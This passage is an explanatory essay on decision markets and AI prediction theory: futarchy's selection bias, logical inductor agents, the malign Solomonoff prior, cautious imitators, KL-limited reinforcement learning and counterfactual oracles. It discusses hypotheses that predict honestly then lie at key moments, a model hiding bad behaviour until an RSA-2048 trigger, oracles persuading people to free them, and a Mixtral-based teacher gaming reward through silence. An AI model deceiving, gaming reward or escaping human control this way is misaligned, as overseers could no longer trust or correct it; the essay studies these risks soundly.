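The trader no longer profits from lying about B. Lowering B from 80 to 65 per cent costs him an average of 1,000 × 0.15² = $22.50, whichever developer looks better at the end. He therefore expects to lose $12.50 if he lies and to gain $10 if he is honest.

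But the honest trader now has to risk $2,600 for an average gain of $10. The theorem assumes that traders care only about averages, but many people would decline that bet. The manager may also owe $1,400, which would rise to $7,000 if A's chance of being chosen were 1 per cent instead of 5. Chen and colleagues therefore set each option's minimum chance at the largest possible payment before multiplication, divided by the budget. With a payment of $70 and a budget of $1,400, the minimum is 5 per cent. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes insurance that would pass the organiser's risk to a third party.

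The organiser also has to sometimes choose a worse option on purpose. Hiring A 5 per cent of the time lowers the average chance of finishing on time by only half a percentage point. But if there were ten candidates and each needed at least a 5 per cent chance of being hired, the manager would hire the best one at most 55 per cent of the time. And if one option were a dangerous drug, choosing it even 5 per cent of the time could be far too often.

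Chen and colleagues admit that such a promise is hard to believe, because managers prefer faster developers. If traders expect the manager to ignore the dice when they select A, multiplying the payments for A does not help. The theorem also applies to one prediction at a time, so a trader who plans to trade again may still mislead others and profit from their mistakes later.

### What being chosen reveals

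Even a trader who isn't trying to manipulate the market may have good reason to bid a price that differs from the one she thinks an option would cause. The blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), illustrates this with a market on Tesla's share price if its board fires Elon Musk. Traders might think a new chief executive would do slightly better, but they have also heard a rumour that the chair of the board hates Musk and wants to ruin him. If the chair fires him, the rumour is probably true, and she may go on to harm the company. The share price "if Musk is fired" would then be low even though firing him would help.

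The price estimates P(outcome | decision), but the board needs P(outcome | do(decision)). A judge's private clues cause the same problem in bail records. The objection is older than the 2025 debate. Hanson's lecture slides, *Conditional Markets*, list "decision selection bias" as a potential problem, and the 2015 post *Prediction Markets are Confounded* argues that it could lead a futarchy to make the wrong choice.

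Letting the prices alone determine the decision would avoid involving a chair with secret motives. Dynomight objects to this with an example of two coins. Coin A has a 60 per cent chance of landing heads. Coin B gives the same result on every flip, and a trader thinks there is a 59 per cent chance that it always lands heads and a 41 per cent chance that it always lands tails. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refund all bets on the other.

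A trader who expects others to discover which kind coin B is should bid more for it than for coin A. If coin B turns out to be the heads kind, its price will rise, the organiser will flip it and she will win. If it is the tails kind, its price will collapse, the organiser will not flip it and she will get her money back. Bolton Bailey tried this with a real market that revealed coin B's nature 24 hours before closing. Until the reveal, traders priced coin B far above coin A.

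### Can better timing remove the bias?

In the discussion under Dynomight's essay, Nate Soares replied that the argument fails for anyone whose own bid changes the decision. A trader who pushes a coin's price over the decision threshold can't take the high price as a sign that someone else knows something. Dynomight accepted that a trader who knows she is the last to bid should bid her real belief, but worried that everyone would then wait until the last second to bid.

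In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that the coin prices are badly biased. He blames the order of events, in which traders set a price before new information arrives and the organiser decides after it. In Bailey's experiment, the prices were right by the time the market closed, but Dynomight designed a second version in which they can be wrong even at closing. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes and a 1 in 30 chance that the organiser reveals coin B's nature, so each is equally likely to come first.

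The price of coin B before the revelation, U, can be worked out from these chances. Half the time the market closes first and the organiser flips coin B, which is worth 59 cents on average. The other half of the time the revelation comes first, and a contract is worth $1 if coin B is the heads kind and a refund of U if it isn't. Therefore

U = 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × (0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × U)

which gives U = 0.74. Coin B trades at 74 cents against 60 for coin A, and the organiser flips the worse coin whenever the market closes early. This costs only one percentage point here, but a trick coin with a 50 per cent chance of being the heads kind would trade at 67 cents and also beat coin A. Soares's reply doesn't rescue this market. A trader who lifts coin B from 59 to 61 cents tips the decision herself and still expects to gain about 10 cents per contract, because she may get a refund if the news is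 bad.

Hanson's remedy is to hold a separate market just before each moment when the organiser might decide, with "wait" as one of the options, so that no news can arrive between the price and the decision. In his earlier post *Decision Selection Bias*, he also recommends letting insiders trade so that prices include what they know. Where the bias remains, he suggests randomly rejecting about 5 per cent of the changes that the market would have accepted. This is less burdensome than randomly adopting changes it would have rejected, but he concedes that estimates for adopting a change could still be biased. A reader asked whether even the estimates for rejection would be sound unless the market counted only the random rejections.

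### A statue that signals good times

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, a later essay, argues that markets create this bias even without insiders or late news. Its example is a proposal to build a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square. If traders believe that people approve such extravagance only when the economy is strong, approval is a sign of good times. Contracts on welfare "if the market approves the bull" are then worth more, even though the statue is a waste. Conversely, the market could reject a useful bailout because approval would suggest that a crisis was coming.

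Suppose good and bad times are equally likely, welfare is 100 points higher in good times, and the statue lowers it by 5. If the market approves the statue 70 per cent of the time in good times and 30 per cent in bad times, good times make up 70 per cent of approvals and 30 per cent of rejections. The price conditional on approval is then 100 × (0.7 − 0.3) − 5 = 35 points higher than the price conditional on rejection. Deciding 5 per cent of cases by a coin toss, without changing the payments, would reduce the gap only to 33 points.

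The weak point of the essay's model is that it assumes the 70 per cent figure instead of deriving it from how people trade. If closing prices already reflect everything the traders know about the economy, traders learn nothing new from approval and the gap disappears. The essay argues in reply that a trader can never be sure others don't know more. That is most plausible when information is scattered, which is also when markets are supposed to be most useful.

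The essay also considers settling bets only in the 1 per cent of cases that a coin toss decides. Some proposals for AI oracles similarly score a prediction only when nobody reads it. Under the essay's rule, a bad contractor could bid up its own price in the market, because the coin toss would choose it, and its bets would count, only one time in 200. If officials usually followed prices, the contractor could risk nearly 160 times the value of the contract and still expect a profit. But this calculation leaves out the multiplied payments. If a bet that counts one time in 200 pays or costs 200 times as much, the contractor can risk only about 0.8 times the contract's value, and other people have a reason to bet against it.

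Chen and colleagues' scheme can both reveal what a policy would cause and let officials act on the answer, provided traders care only about their trading profits. Dynomight's essay concludes that no way of paying traders can do both, but its theorem applies only where the organiser cancels every bet on an option whose price is too low. In the coin example, the scheme would still flip coin B 5 per cent of the time after traders discovered that it was the tails kind, and anyone who had overrated it would then lose twenty times as much. The larger losses make up for the rarity of these flips, so the bad cases count in full and a trader's best report is 59 per cent. The contractor remains a problem because it profits from the decision itself, a motive that Chen and colleagues leave out.

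### Evidence from real markets

In the mid-2000s, the car maker Ford ran internal markets on whether customers would like a proposed feature if the company tested it with them. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that features trading at low and middling prices did much worse than those prices implied. The essay on futarchy suggests that employees saw a decision to test a feature as a sign that it had some merit, but it calls this evidence circumstantial. Ford never showed some of those features to customers, so a simpler explanation is that the researchers may have counted cancelled bets as losses.

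Some organisations that manage digital currencies already use decision markets. According to the slides of Butter's *futarchy today* (2024), MetaDAO used its own token's price as the measure of success, while markets planned for Uniswap and Optimism would use other measures, partly to avoid confounding. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways to make a token trade higher "if the proposal passes" without creating matching value for its holders, and argues that people still need to screen proposals. A record of successful decisions would be limited evidence, because the prices of rejected proposals are never settled and the record can't show how often the market turned down something better.

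### A reasoner built as a market

The same gap appears inside a single reasoner if its beliefs work like market prices. A *logical inductor* is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, including statements about what a computer program will output. The probabilities are the prices at which simple programs, called traders, bet on the statements. The method sets these prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

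In 2017, Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in the mathematical theory of agents, described an agent that uses these prices to choose between $5 and $10. Its utility is 0.5 if it takes $5 and 1 if it takes $10. The agent makes whichever choice has the higher expected utility according to the market.

Suppose one trader starts with most of the market's money. It bets that utility will be 0.5 if the agent takes the $5 and zero if it takes the $10. The agent takes the $5, which confirms the first bet and cancels the second. The trader loses nothing, so it can repeat both bets in every later round. Garrabrant shows that, with a logical inductor, the agent can therefore keep taking the $5 forever. The trader's bet on the $10 has the same role as the twins in AIXI's dogmatic prior.

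Researchers use a starting market with one very rich trader as a worst case, partly because the behaviour of logical inductors is hard to analyse exactly. This agent could also escape by proving from its own code what the $10 is worth. Garrabrant is concerned with harder problems, in which an agent can't find such a proof and has to learn from experience.

### Why occasional random actions help only partly

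Garrabrant considers making the agent take any action whose market probability falls below a small threshold, such as 1 per cent. The agent then sometimes takes the $10, so the rich trader's bet counts and the trader loses its money. Eventually the agent takes the $10 nearly all the time. Only raising the market's probability that the agent takes the $10 wouldn't work, because the trader loses money only when the agent actually takes it.

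An agent that tries everything will eventually try something disastrous. A less obvious problem is that taking an action at random can have different consequences from being the sort of agent that takes it. For example, suppose the agent also receives $100 times the market's probability that the agent will take the $5. This resembles *Newcomb's problem*, in which a predictor rewards people it expects to turn down a smaller sum.

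| Agent's habit | Total if it takes the $5 this time | Total if it takes the $10 this time |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the $5 in 99% of rounds | $104 | $109 |
| Takes the $10 in 99% of rounds | $6 | $11 |

The market can't predict when the agent will act at random, so an experiment never changes the market's prediction. Each experiment therefore correctly shows that taking the $10 earns $5 more in that round. The agent learns to take the $10 and earns about $11 a round, whereas a habit of taking the $5 would have earned it about $104. Its experiments accurately measured the effect of departing from its habit in a single round, but not the effect of having a different habit.

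### Demski on counterfactuals

Abram Demski later took a different approach in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*. He compares two values an agent might assign to an action. The *conditional expectation* is the value the agent expects after adding "I take this action" to what it knows. The *counterfactual expectation* is the value it uses to compare its options. Demski argues that the two should be equal, because otherwise someone could offer the agent a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that it would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss.

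Demski's argument concerns a different situation from Dynomight's claim that conditional probabilities are the wrong ones for decisions, though the two seem to contradict each other. Demski is discussing the beliefs of one agent that makes its own decision. In the Tesla market, the traders' prices reflect their uncertainty about the chair's motives, which she already knows.

He doesn't want the agent to calculate counterfactual expectations *from* conditional ones, however, because of a puzzle called Troll Bridge. Crossing a bridge is worth 10 and staying put is worth nothing. A troll will blow up the bridge, at a cost of 10, if the agent crosses and its system of logic is inconsistent. The system is in fact consistent, so the bridge is safe. But the agent reasons as follows:

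- If I could prove that crossing leads to an explosion, I wouldn't cross.
- If I crossed despite such a proof, my logic would have to be inconsistent, and the troll would blow up the bridge.
- So if there is a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, crossing does lead to one.

By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S can also prove S. The agent therefore proves that crossing leads to an explosion, so it never crosses.

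In Demski's proposal, the agent would learn its counterfactual expectations separately, and they would come to match the conditional ones where it had good feedback. An imagined proof of disaster would then lower the conditional expectation without necessarily lowering the counterfactual one. The agent might cross even in the imagined case, so the first step of the argument would fail, and both expectations could stay at 10. Demski says he has not yet constructed such an agent.

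He also rejects forced exploration, since an agent that had to try everything would eventually press a button that destroyed the world. He prefers an agent that experiments only when the information seems worth the expected loss. Such an agent might well expose Garrabrant's rich trader. If it gave the $10 even a 1 per cent chance of being worth its full value, trying it once would lose 0.49 on average and gain 0.005 in every later round, so the test would be worthwhile if more than 98 rounds remained. But if the trader's bets implied that taking the $10 would also ruin every later round, having more rounds left would only make the test look worse. Demski accepts that any guarantee of learning needs some assumption about traps, and he suggests that people might eventually tell the agent where the traps are.

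## Hostile hypotheses: false predictions that cost nothing

Researchers put the rich trader into Garrabrant's market on purpose, as a worst case. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that something similar could arise in the best-known mathematical ideal of prediction without anyone putting it there. Some of the simplest hypotheses about our data may describe intelligent beings who predict the data accurately to gain influence over us, then mislead us on an important occasion. The argument is strange, and Christiano doubts that it matters much in practice. But its reasoning about how much a false prediction counts against a hypothesis applies to any hypothesis that is wrong only at chosen moments.

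### Solomonoff's prior

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to predict any sequence of symbols without first choosing a theory about it. His method, like AIXI, gives a program of n bits a weight of 2^−n. The probability of a sequence is the total weight of all the programs that print it. Someone predicting the symbol after 0101 compares the programs that print 01010 with those that print 01011. If the first group has three times the weight of the second, the next symbol has a 75 per cent probability of being 0.

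AIXI extends this method from prediction to action. No computer can carry out either exactly. A program's weight does not depend on how long it runs, so a few lines of code that simulate a universe for billions of years get more weight than a page of code that finishes in a second.

### How a short program could contain liars

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) restates Christiano's argument with the example of predicting what a person will type next. One program simulates our whole universe from the beginning and reads off what the person types. The laws of physics may take little code, but specifying where in the universe to find this one keyboard could take a great deal.

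A rival program simulates a different universe with simpler laws. Xu uses Conway's Game of Life as a model, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few rules. He guesses that a program of 10 to 1,000 bytes could specify a universe in which intelligent life evolves. Some of its inhabitants might work out that they live in a short program and that people elsewhere use Solomonoff's prior to make decisions. To influence those decisions, they could simulate our universe, predict our data, and write their predictions into the part of their world that the program prints. Their program keeps its weight as long as the predictions are correct, so they could predict accurately until a decision they care about comes up, and then write a false prediction.

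The inhabitants have one advantage over the straightforward program. They only have to predict the sequences that someone will feed into a predictor with this prior before an important decision, not every sequence in every universe. Xu guesses that concentrating on people who use a suitable version of the prior is worth a factor of between a million and a billion (20 to 30 bits), and concentrating on important decisions another factor of a thousand (10 bits). The argument depends on whether this advantage outweighs the code needed to specify the other universe.

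Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then lies need not be longer than one that only predicts correctly, because the lie needs no extra code. The code contains the laws and starting state of a universe whose inhabitants later decide to lie for reasons of their own. In the dogmatic prior, nobody intends the threat, so each program has to specify the punishment explicitly.

### Three lies for 20 bits

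Suppose the hostile program starts 20 bits ahead of the true one, or with about a million times its weight. Both predict our data correctly and with near certainty, so the ratio of their weights stays the same. Then the inhabitants lie, giving a probability of 1 per cent to what happens next. This reduces their program's lead by −log₂ 0.01, or about 6.6 bits, which divides its odds relative to the true program by 100. The table shows what happens if they keep lying.

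| Lie | Odds of hostile to true program beforehand | Probability the predictor gives to what then happens |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1,048,576 to 1 | 1% |
| Second | 10,486 to 1 | 1% |
| Third | 105 to 1 | 2% |
| Fourth | about even | 49% |
| Fifth | 1 to 95 | 99% |

The inhabitants can therefore badly mislead the predictor three times. Its losses over the five occasions total 20 bits, the maximum possible for a mixture when the true hypothesis starts 20 bits behind.

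Bigger lies use up more of the program's lead. If the inhabitants give a probability of one in a million to what then happens, that single lie uses up the whole lead of about 20 bits. But if an event really has an even chance of happening and they put it at 40 per cent, their program loses only about 0.03 bits on average. They could make about 680 such distortions before losing 20 bits, and each one might tip a close decision.

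The total loss is limited, but the losses can come at any time. The hostile program loses nothing while its inhabitants wait, so it still has its whole lead after a million correct predictions.

### A threat the agent never tests

These penalties arise because the predictor sees what happens and scores every program on it. An agent that acts on its predictions may never see the result that would show that a prediction was false.

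An agent might decide each day which programs to run on its computer. Xu mentions this kind of decision as one that outsiders might want to control, because they could use it to get a copy of themselves running in our universe. The hostile hypothesis predicts that all reward will stop forever unless the agent runs program X today. The agent runs X, so nothing tests the threat and the odds between the hostile and true hypotheses don't change. The outsiders can make the same threat tomorrow, again without lowering the hostile hypothesis's odds.

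A hostile hypothesis can influence the agent's actions even if it has less weight than the true one. Suppose it has only 10 per cent of the weight, and all the others imply that refusing to run X is harmless. The agent then estimates that refusing has a 10 per cent chance of destroying all its future reward, so it runs X as long as doing so sacrifices less than a tenth of that reward. If the agent only makes predictions, a hypothesis with 10 per cent of the weight can shift a probability by at most 10 percentage points, and it loses weight each time the shift turns out to be wrong.

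A false promise is easier to expose than a false threat. If a hypothesis predicts an enormous reward for running X, the agent runs X, and the missing reward counts against the hypothesis. A reply in the discussion of *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025) points out that threats may therefore stay credible for longer than incentives.

The inhabitants still have to predict everything the agent does see, and if the agent refused even once by accident, the result could weaken or refute their hypothesis. But the agent, like AIXI under the dogmatic prior, expects a deliberate test to be terrible.

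### Wentworth and Christiano on feedback

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, reviewed Xu's post and argued that a pure predictor is safe once it has enough data. Solomonoff's method comes to predict as well as the best program in any world that a computer could simulate, so hostile inhabitants eventually can't mislead it. The guarantee fails when the predictor's output influences its data, because Solomonoff's method is not computable and no program can simulate a world that depends on the method's output. Wentworth's examples include AIXI, whose actions affect what it sees later, and predictions that make themselves come true. He concluded that the problem will probably disappear once researchers understand how to reason about a world from inside it.

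Wentworth acknowledges that nobody knows how much data is enough. The lie calculation shows why that matters, since a program whose inhabitants are waiting to lie loses no weight while its predictions are accurate. Any program that lies has to do so at some point in the sequence, so the danger fades in the limit, but a record of accurate predictions can't show that it has faded yet. His point about AIXI also needs qualifying, because AIXI's on-policy predictions still converge to the truth in any computable environment, and the guarantee fails only for actions it doesn't take.

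Christiano replied that hostile inhabitants need only some important decisions on which the learner gets no feedback and the ability to recognise those decisions. They can then lie about those decisions and nothing else. He agreed that the prior would be harmless if feedback arrived on every important decision and left time to recover from a catastrophe.

Pure predictors can also lack feedback, even though they don't influence the data. A program trained on the commuter's diary has no influence over her route, but its predictions about the tunnel are never scored, so training doesn't penalise false ones. The important cases may not be hard to recognise either, since a request about a large payment or a new weapon shows that the stakes are high.

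Wentworth liked the focus on feedback but thought its role was to show which decision is right. If people can identify the right answer for a whole class of decisions, they can train the predictor on examples before relying on it, and a catastrophe during use is no longer the central issue. For instance, a bank could train a fraud detector on thousands of payments it has already investigated. The next reply in the thread added that the trainers also have to find the inputs on which the predictor would fail. Otherwise, the first such input in real use could be disastrous, even if everyone would have known the right answer.

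A single irreversible decision shows why both requirements matter. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives an example in which people ask a predictor what someone in a sealed room will say after thinking for a year. Suppose they act on the answer immediately. When the person's real words arrive a year later, a program that lied loses much of its weight. But if its false answer was a message that persuaded people to hand over control, that one lie has already given the program's inhabitants what they wanted, and they no longer need the weight.

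Training beforehand on cases with known answers would help only if the inhabitants couldn't tell those cases from the real one. A comment on Michael Cohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021) mentions an extreme way to tell them apart. A model could behave well until its input includes the factors of RSA-2048, a published number too large to factor with known methods and today's computers. Trainers can't put those factors in a training case because they don't know them.

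Wentworth is therefore right that timely information about the correct answer would expose a lie, even if it came before the decision. But Christiano's two conditions are sufficient to cause the problem whenever the hostile hypothesis has enough weight, and understanding how a predictor fits into its world would not by itself provide the missing answers.

### Do hostile programs have enough weight?

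The inhabitants of a simulated universe can't see what the program simulating them prints, because its output has no effect inside their world. For every program that prints 1 when a certain cell is on, an equally short one prints 0. Christiano expects the inhabitants to work out the simplest ways of reading symbols from their universe and to send predictions through several of them. If they guessed wrong about whether "on" means 1 or 0, they would lose only one bit, since half of the programs would still print the right symbols. They would lose far more if the likely places to read from were out of reach or full of things they valued.

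Inhabitants of different universes may also want opposite things, so their influences could cancel. Xu replies that one especially simple universe might have most of the weight, or that many universes could take turns. Another review of his post objects that nobody has compared the number of such universes that fit into short programs with the number of people who would use the prior to make decisions. Xu's factors of a million and a thousand are guesses, so the 20-bit lead is also a guess.

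Limiting computation may not exclude hostile hypotheses. The *speed prior* penalises a program by the logarithm of its running time, so one that takes 2^100 steps loses 100 bits. This counts against a program that evolves a civilisation that then simulates ours, but it also counts against the true program, because fully simulating our universe would take a huge number of steps too. The programs that do well under such a limit would have to reason about the world with less computation. *Some problems with making induction benign* warns that a short, efficient program could reason abstractly about whether aliens control our surroundings without simulating them.

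A reader of *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* suggested considering only programs below a fixed length and running time. The total error would still be limited, but another reader replied that this limit leaves room for well-timed lies and for false predictions about actions the agent is unlikely to choose.

Christiano wrote in his exchange with Wentworth that the problem is "unlikely to be very important in realistic cases". He argued that a learner whose hypotheses contain agents much smarter than itself uses its computing power badly, so its designers should avoid that situation anyway. This is reassuring only if designers are able to avoid it. Vanessa Kosoy, who has developed the theory of infra-Bayesian agents, thinks the threat extends well beyond Solomonoff's method, to any powerful reasoner that prefers simple explanations and whose hypotheses are about its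 own observations.

In 2024, *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* asked how the inhabitants could understand the prior well enough to control its predictions with less computing power than using it requires. Anyone who actually used Solomonoff's prior would run the inhabitants' universe as one program among many, and so would have far more computing power than they do. One reply was that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem vary enormously in efficiency. That makes a shortcut possible but doesn't show that one exists in this case.

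*Changing my mind*, the 2025 reconsideration, withdraws an earlier objection, which assumed that Solomonoff's prior is correct, so that if it gives a simulation significant probability, we should too. But the prior doesn't account for a predictor having to run on a computer somewhere. Under the prior, the data could just as well come from inside a star or a dust cloud, so a hypothesis about our universe needs extra bits to specify a sensor that belongs to a decision-maker. A hypothesis about simulators who care only about decision-makers needs fewer extra bits, because that interest already supplies much of the information. The prior therefore contains an error that hostile programs could exploit.

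The post still finds the attack unlikely. The other universe would have to be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly quickly, and contain beings with vast computing power who care about other universes. Turning points that are easy to describe also become rarer over time, so a learner that keeps passing them without interference should eventually stop expecting interference, although this could take many years. Wei Dai, whose argument the post discusses, suggests that simulators could abandon each simulation after its false prediction and start another from our universe's current state. But the later simulations had their share of the prior's weight from the beginning, so the limit on total loss applies to all of them together. The post guesses that the prior is probably harmless in practice.

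### Asking when the leading models disagree

A hypothesis can be dangerous if it is accurate on ordinary occasions and wrong on an important one. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and Hutter (2021) propose a defence for an *imitator*, a program that learns to act as a demonstrator would. Their imitator keeps several models of the demonstrator and requests help when the leading ones disagree.

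The learner ranks the models by posterior weight and counts a model as leading if its weight is at least a small fraction, α, of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any leading model assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 100 per cent, and with the remaining probability the learner asks the demonstrator to act.

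Suppose the imitator is learning from a clerk who approves payments. Its two leading models have made the same prediction for every previous payment, but their predictions differ for a very large one.

| | Approve | Refuse | Ask the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| True model of the clerk | 10% | 90% | – |
| Hostile model | 99% | 1% | – |
| Cautious imitator | 10% | 1% | 89% |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator that gave the hostile model a million times the weight of the true one would approve the payment 99 per cent of the time. The cautious imitator approves it without asking the clerk only 10 per cent of the time, as often as the clerk would. If it asks and the clerk refuses, the hostile model's odds relative to the true one are divided by 90.

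As long as the true model is among the leading ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. To be 99 per cent sure that the true model stays among them, the designers have to set α below 1 per cent of its prior weight. For a true model that starts 20 bits behind, that means about one in 100 million. Cohen and Hutter also prove that requests for help become rare. The sum of the cubed probabilities of asking at each step is finite over all time, so the imitator can't keep asking with a probability of 10 per cent for ever.

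The total number of requests could still be enormous. A reader of Cohen's post describes many false models that each depart from the truth on a different occasion, so each question eliminates only one. If a typical false model were 100 bits simpler than the true one, about 2^100 false models could rank ahead of it, and no clerk could answer that many questions. Cohen doubts that the false models would spread out like this, because some occasions are much better for a lie than others and no single hostile model gains by exhausting the clerk for the benefit of the rest. He also thinks the true model may well be simpler, because a hostile model has to compute both the truth and when to depart from it. Both points remain unresolved in the discussion.

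The method also assumes that the true model is among those the imitator considers and that waiting for an answer is safe. Cohen claims to have solved the problem only for ideal Bayesian reasoning. If developers replaced the leading models with a group of similarly trained neural networks, the networks might all make the same mistake and therefore not disagree.

### Why asking suits imitation better than free action

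The models disagree about what the clerk would do, so the clerk can settle the disagreement. Each model gets a score as soon as she acts, and her employers already accept her decision.

An agent choosing freely needs to know instead what will happen if it refuses to run program X. A person can tell it to refuse, but unless she already knows that the threat is empty, she is risking the predicted disaster too. Her answer shows only what she would do, so the agent would have to actually refuse to find out what follows.

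Reinforcement learning methods that ask an adviser for help therefore need stronger assumptions. In one approach discussed in the comments on Cohen's post, the adviser must have at least some minimum chance of taking the best action and a far smaller chance of taking an unsafe one. An imitator doesn't need to find the best action, but for the same reason it can't do much better than its demonstrator.

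### A Bayesian imitator in unfamiliar situations

Developers of language models often train a model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to make it earn more reward while limiting its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. They aim to improve performance without producing behaviour that people would never show. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this limit is unreliable when the original model is a Bayesian imitator.

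The divergence can be small at both stages and still allow the agent to do something the demonstrator would never do. Suppose the demonstrator never presses a certain button, but the imitator has too little data to rule it out and gives it a 1 per cent chance. An agent that matches the imitator perfectly will press the button 1 per cent of the time, so its divergence from the demonstrator is infinite.

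Unfamiliar situations make this much worse. Any model of the demonstrator has an altered version with one extra rule: after a certain event happens for the first time, do whatever earns the most reward. Both versions make the same predictions until the event, so no amount of earlier data can separate them. If the rule takes 25 bits of code, the altered models keep at least 2^−25 of the total weight. Once the event happens, an agent can pursue nearly the maximum reward while diverging from the imitator by at most 25 bits. No data has tested the predictions about what people would do after the event, and an agent searching for reward will favor the one that allows more reward, even if the altered models have very little weight and nobody intended the error.

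More training data helps only by making it harder to find simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that this improvement is very slow, because the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

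They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, a language model trained to predict text. Mixtral played the student in a written conversation, and a second program, which started out behaving like Mixtral, played the teacher. The teacher earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. The researchers limited the teacher's total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 *nats* per conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

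With an allowance of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so a long series of silences produced a high total reward. The teacher used much of its allowance at the start to establish the pattern. Mixtral then predicted more silence, so continuing used very little of the allowance. With 10 nats, the teacher moved towards the same behaviour with moderate success. In longer conversations with the larger allowance, silence was even more common, although the average divergence per word was smaller.

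An allowance of 10 nats roughly permits behaviour that Mixtral gives a 1 in 22,000 chance. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even that share of real conversations would have a teacher repeatedly ignoring a student who had just written, "I didn't want to bother you." When another language model compared transcripts, it chose the original Mixtral teacher over the one allowed 20 nats 89 per cent of the time. These results support the claim that a predictor gives simple behaviour people wouldn't show enough probability for reinforcement learning to exploit it. They don't test the whole theory, because Mixtral isn't an ideal Bayesian reasoner. The proof also requires the behaviour to be simple *because* it earns the most reward, and the researchers acknowledge that this wasn't true of silence.

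They propose measuring the agent's divergence from the cautious imitator instead. As long as the true model is among the leading ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would, so an agent that stays within a given divergence of the imitator is at least as close to the demonstrator. The agent therefore can't take any action the demonstrator would never take. When the leading models' predictions differ too much to allow any action, the agent has to ask for help.

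This lets the agent pursue reward without having to test threats, but it also rules out useful actions that no demonstrator would take. Nobody yet knows how to compute the cautious imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to rely on such a group where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every important possibility.

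## Predictors trained without feedback from their own use

In the Mixtral experiment, the teacher program learned to steer the conversation because its reward depended on the student's replies. Training can likewise teach a forecasting program to steer events if its forecasts influence the events that determine its score. Some designs for safe AI therefore train the predictor without feedback from the effects of its answers. This removes the reward for steering, but many of the predictions that matter most for safety still go unchecked.

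### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose a program forecasts the chance that a bank will fail this year, and the bank's customers read the forecast. (The figures are invented.) If the forecast is 10 per cent, or there is no forecast, the bank fails 10 per cent of the time. If the forecast is 99 per cent, customers rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails 99 per cent of the time. Both forecasts are accurate, but the second scores higher because the outcome is more certain. If the score is 1 minus the squared error, the average is 0.91 for a forecast of 10 per cent and 0.99 for a forecast of 99 per cent. Training the program for the highest score would therefore teach it to make the forecast that causes a bank run.

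In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. A predictor is *performatively stable* if it is at least as accurate as any alternative on the outcomes that result from its own use. Both bank forecasts are stable in this sense.

Ordinary retraining can lead to a stable forecast without anyone intending it. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives the example of a company whose profit is 70 per cent of what it would have been without a forecast, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. If the company would have earned 6 without a forecast, it earns 7.8 when the forecast is 6. If the developers retrain on that result, the next forecast is 7.8 and the company earns 8.9. With further retraining, the forecasts keep rising towards 10.5, where the forecast equals the profit.

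*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that this tendency is widespread, because learning methods that keep their total error close to that of the best fixed predictor also reach performative stability once people use them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) constructs predictors that shape events even though no efficient test can distinguish their predictions from the true outcomes, so people can't detect the influence from a good record either.

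### Scoring answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is the *counterfactual oracle*, a question-answering system that earns reward only when nobody sees its answer. On a small random share of occasions, the answer goes to an automatic checker, which waits for the outcome and scores it. On all other occasions, the oracle shuts down with no reward before anyone reads the answer. Its reward is

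R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the answer, and S is a proper scoring rule. The best answer is then the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads it.

Suppose the designers hide 1 per cent of the oracle's forecasts about the bank. When a forecast is hidden, there is no bank run, so the bank fails 10 per cent of the time whatever the oracle predicted.

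| Forecast of failure | Average reward if people always read it and every answer is scored | Average reward if only the hidden 1% count |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.0091 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.0012 |

The alarming forecast now gets a lower score, because it can't cause a bank run when nobody sees it. The same reasoning removes the reward for an answer that persuades its readers to release the oracle from human control, provided the oracle can't manipulate the checker. Hiding answers less often lowers all expected rewards in the same proportion, so their ranking stays the same. The designer doesn't need to divide scores by probabilities, as a decision market must, because every answer has the same chance of staying hidden. But a lower hiding rate slows learning. At 1 per cent, the oracle has to answer about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scores.

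Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Its error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones, because under their formula, publishing a forecast that would have been correct if hidden makes the company earn 30 per cent more than the forecast. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) describes the same trade-off, in which a model of what would happen without a system does not minimise errors once people use the system.

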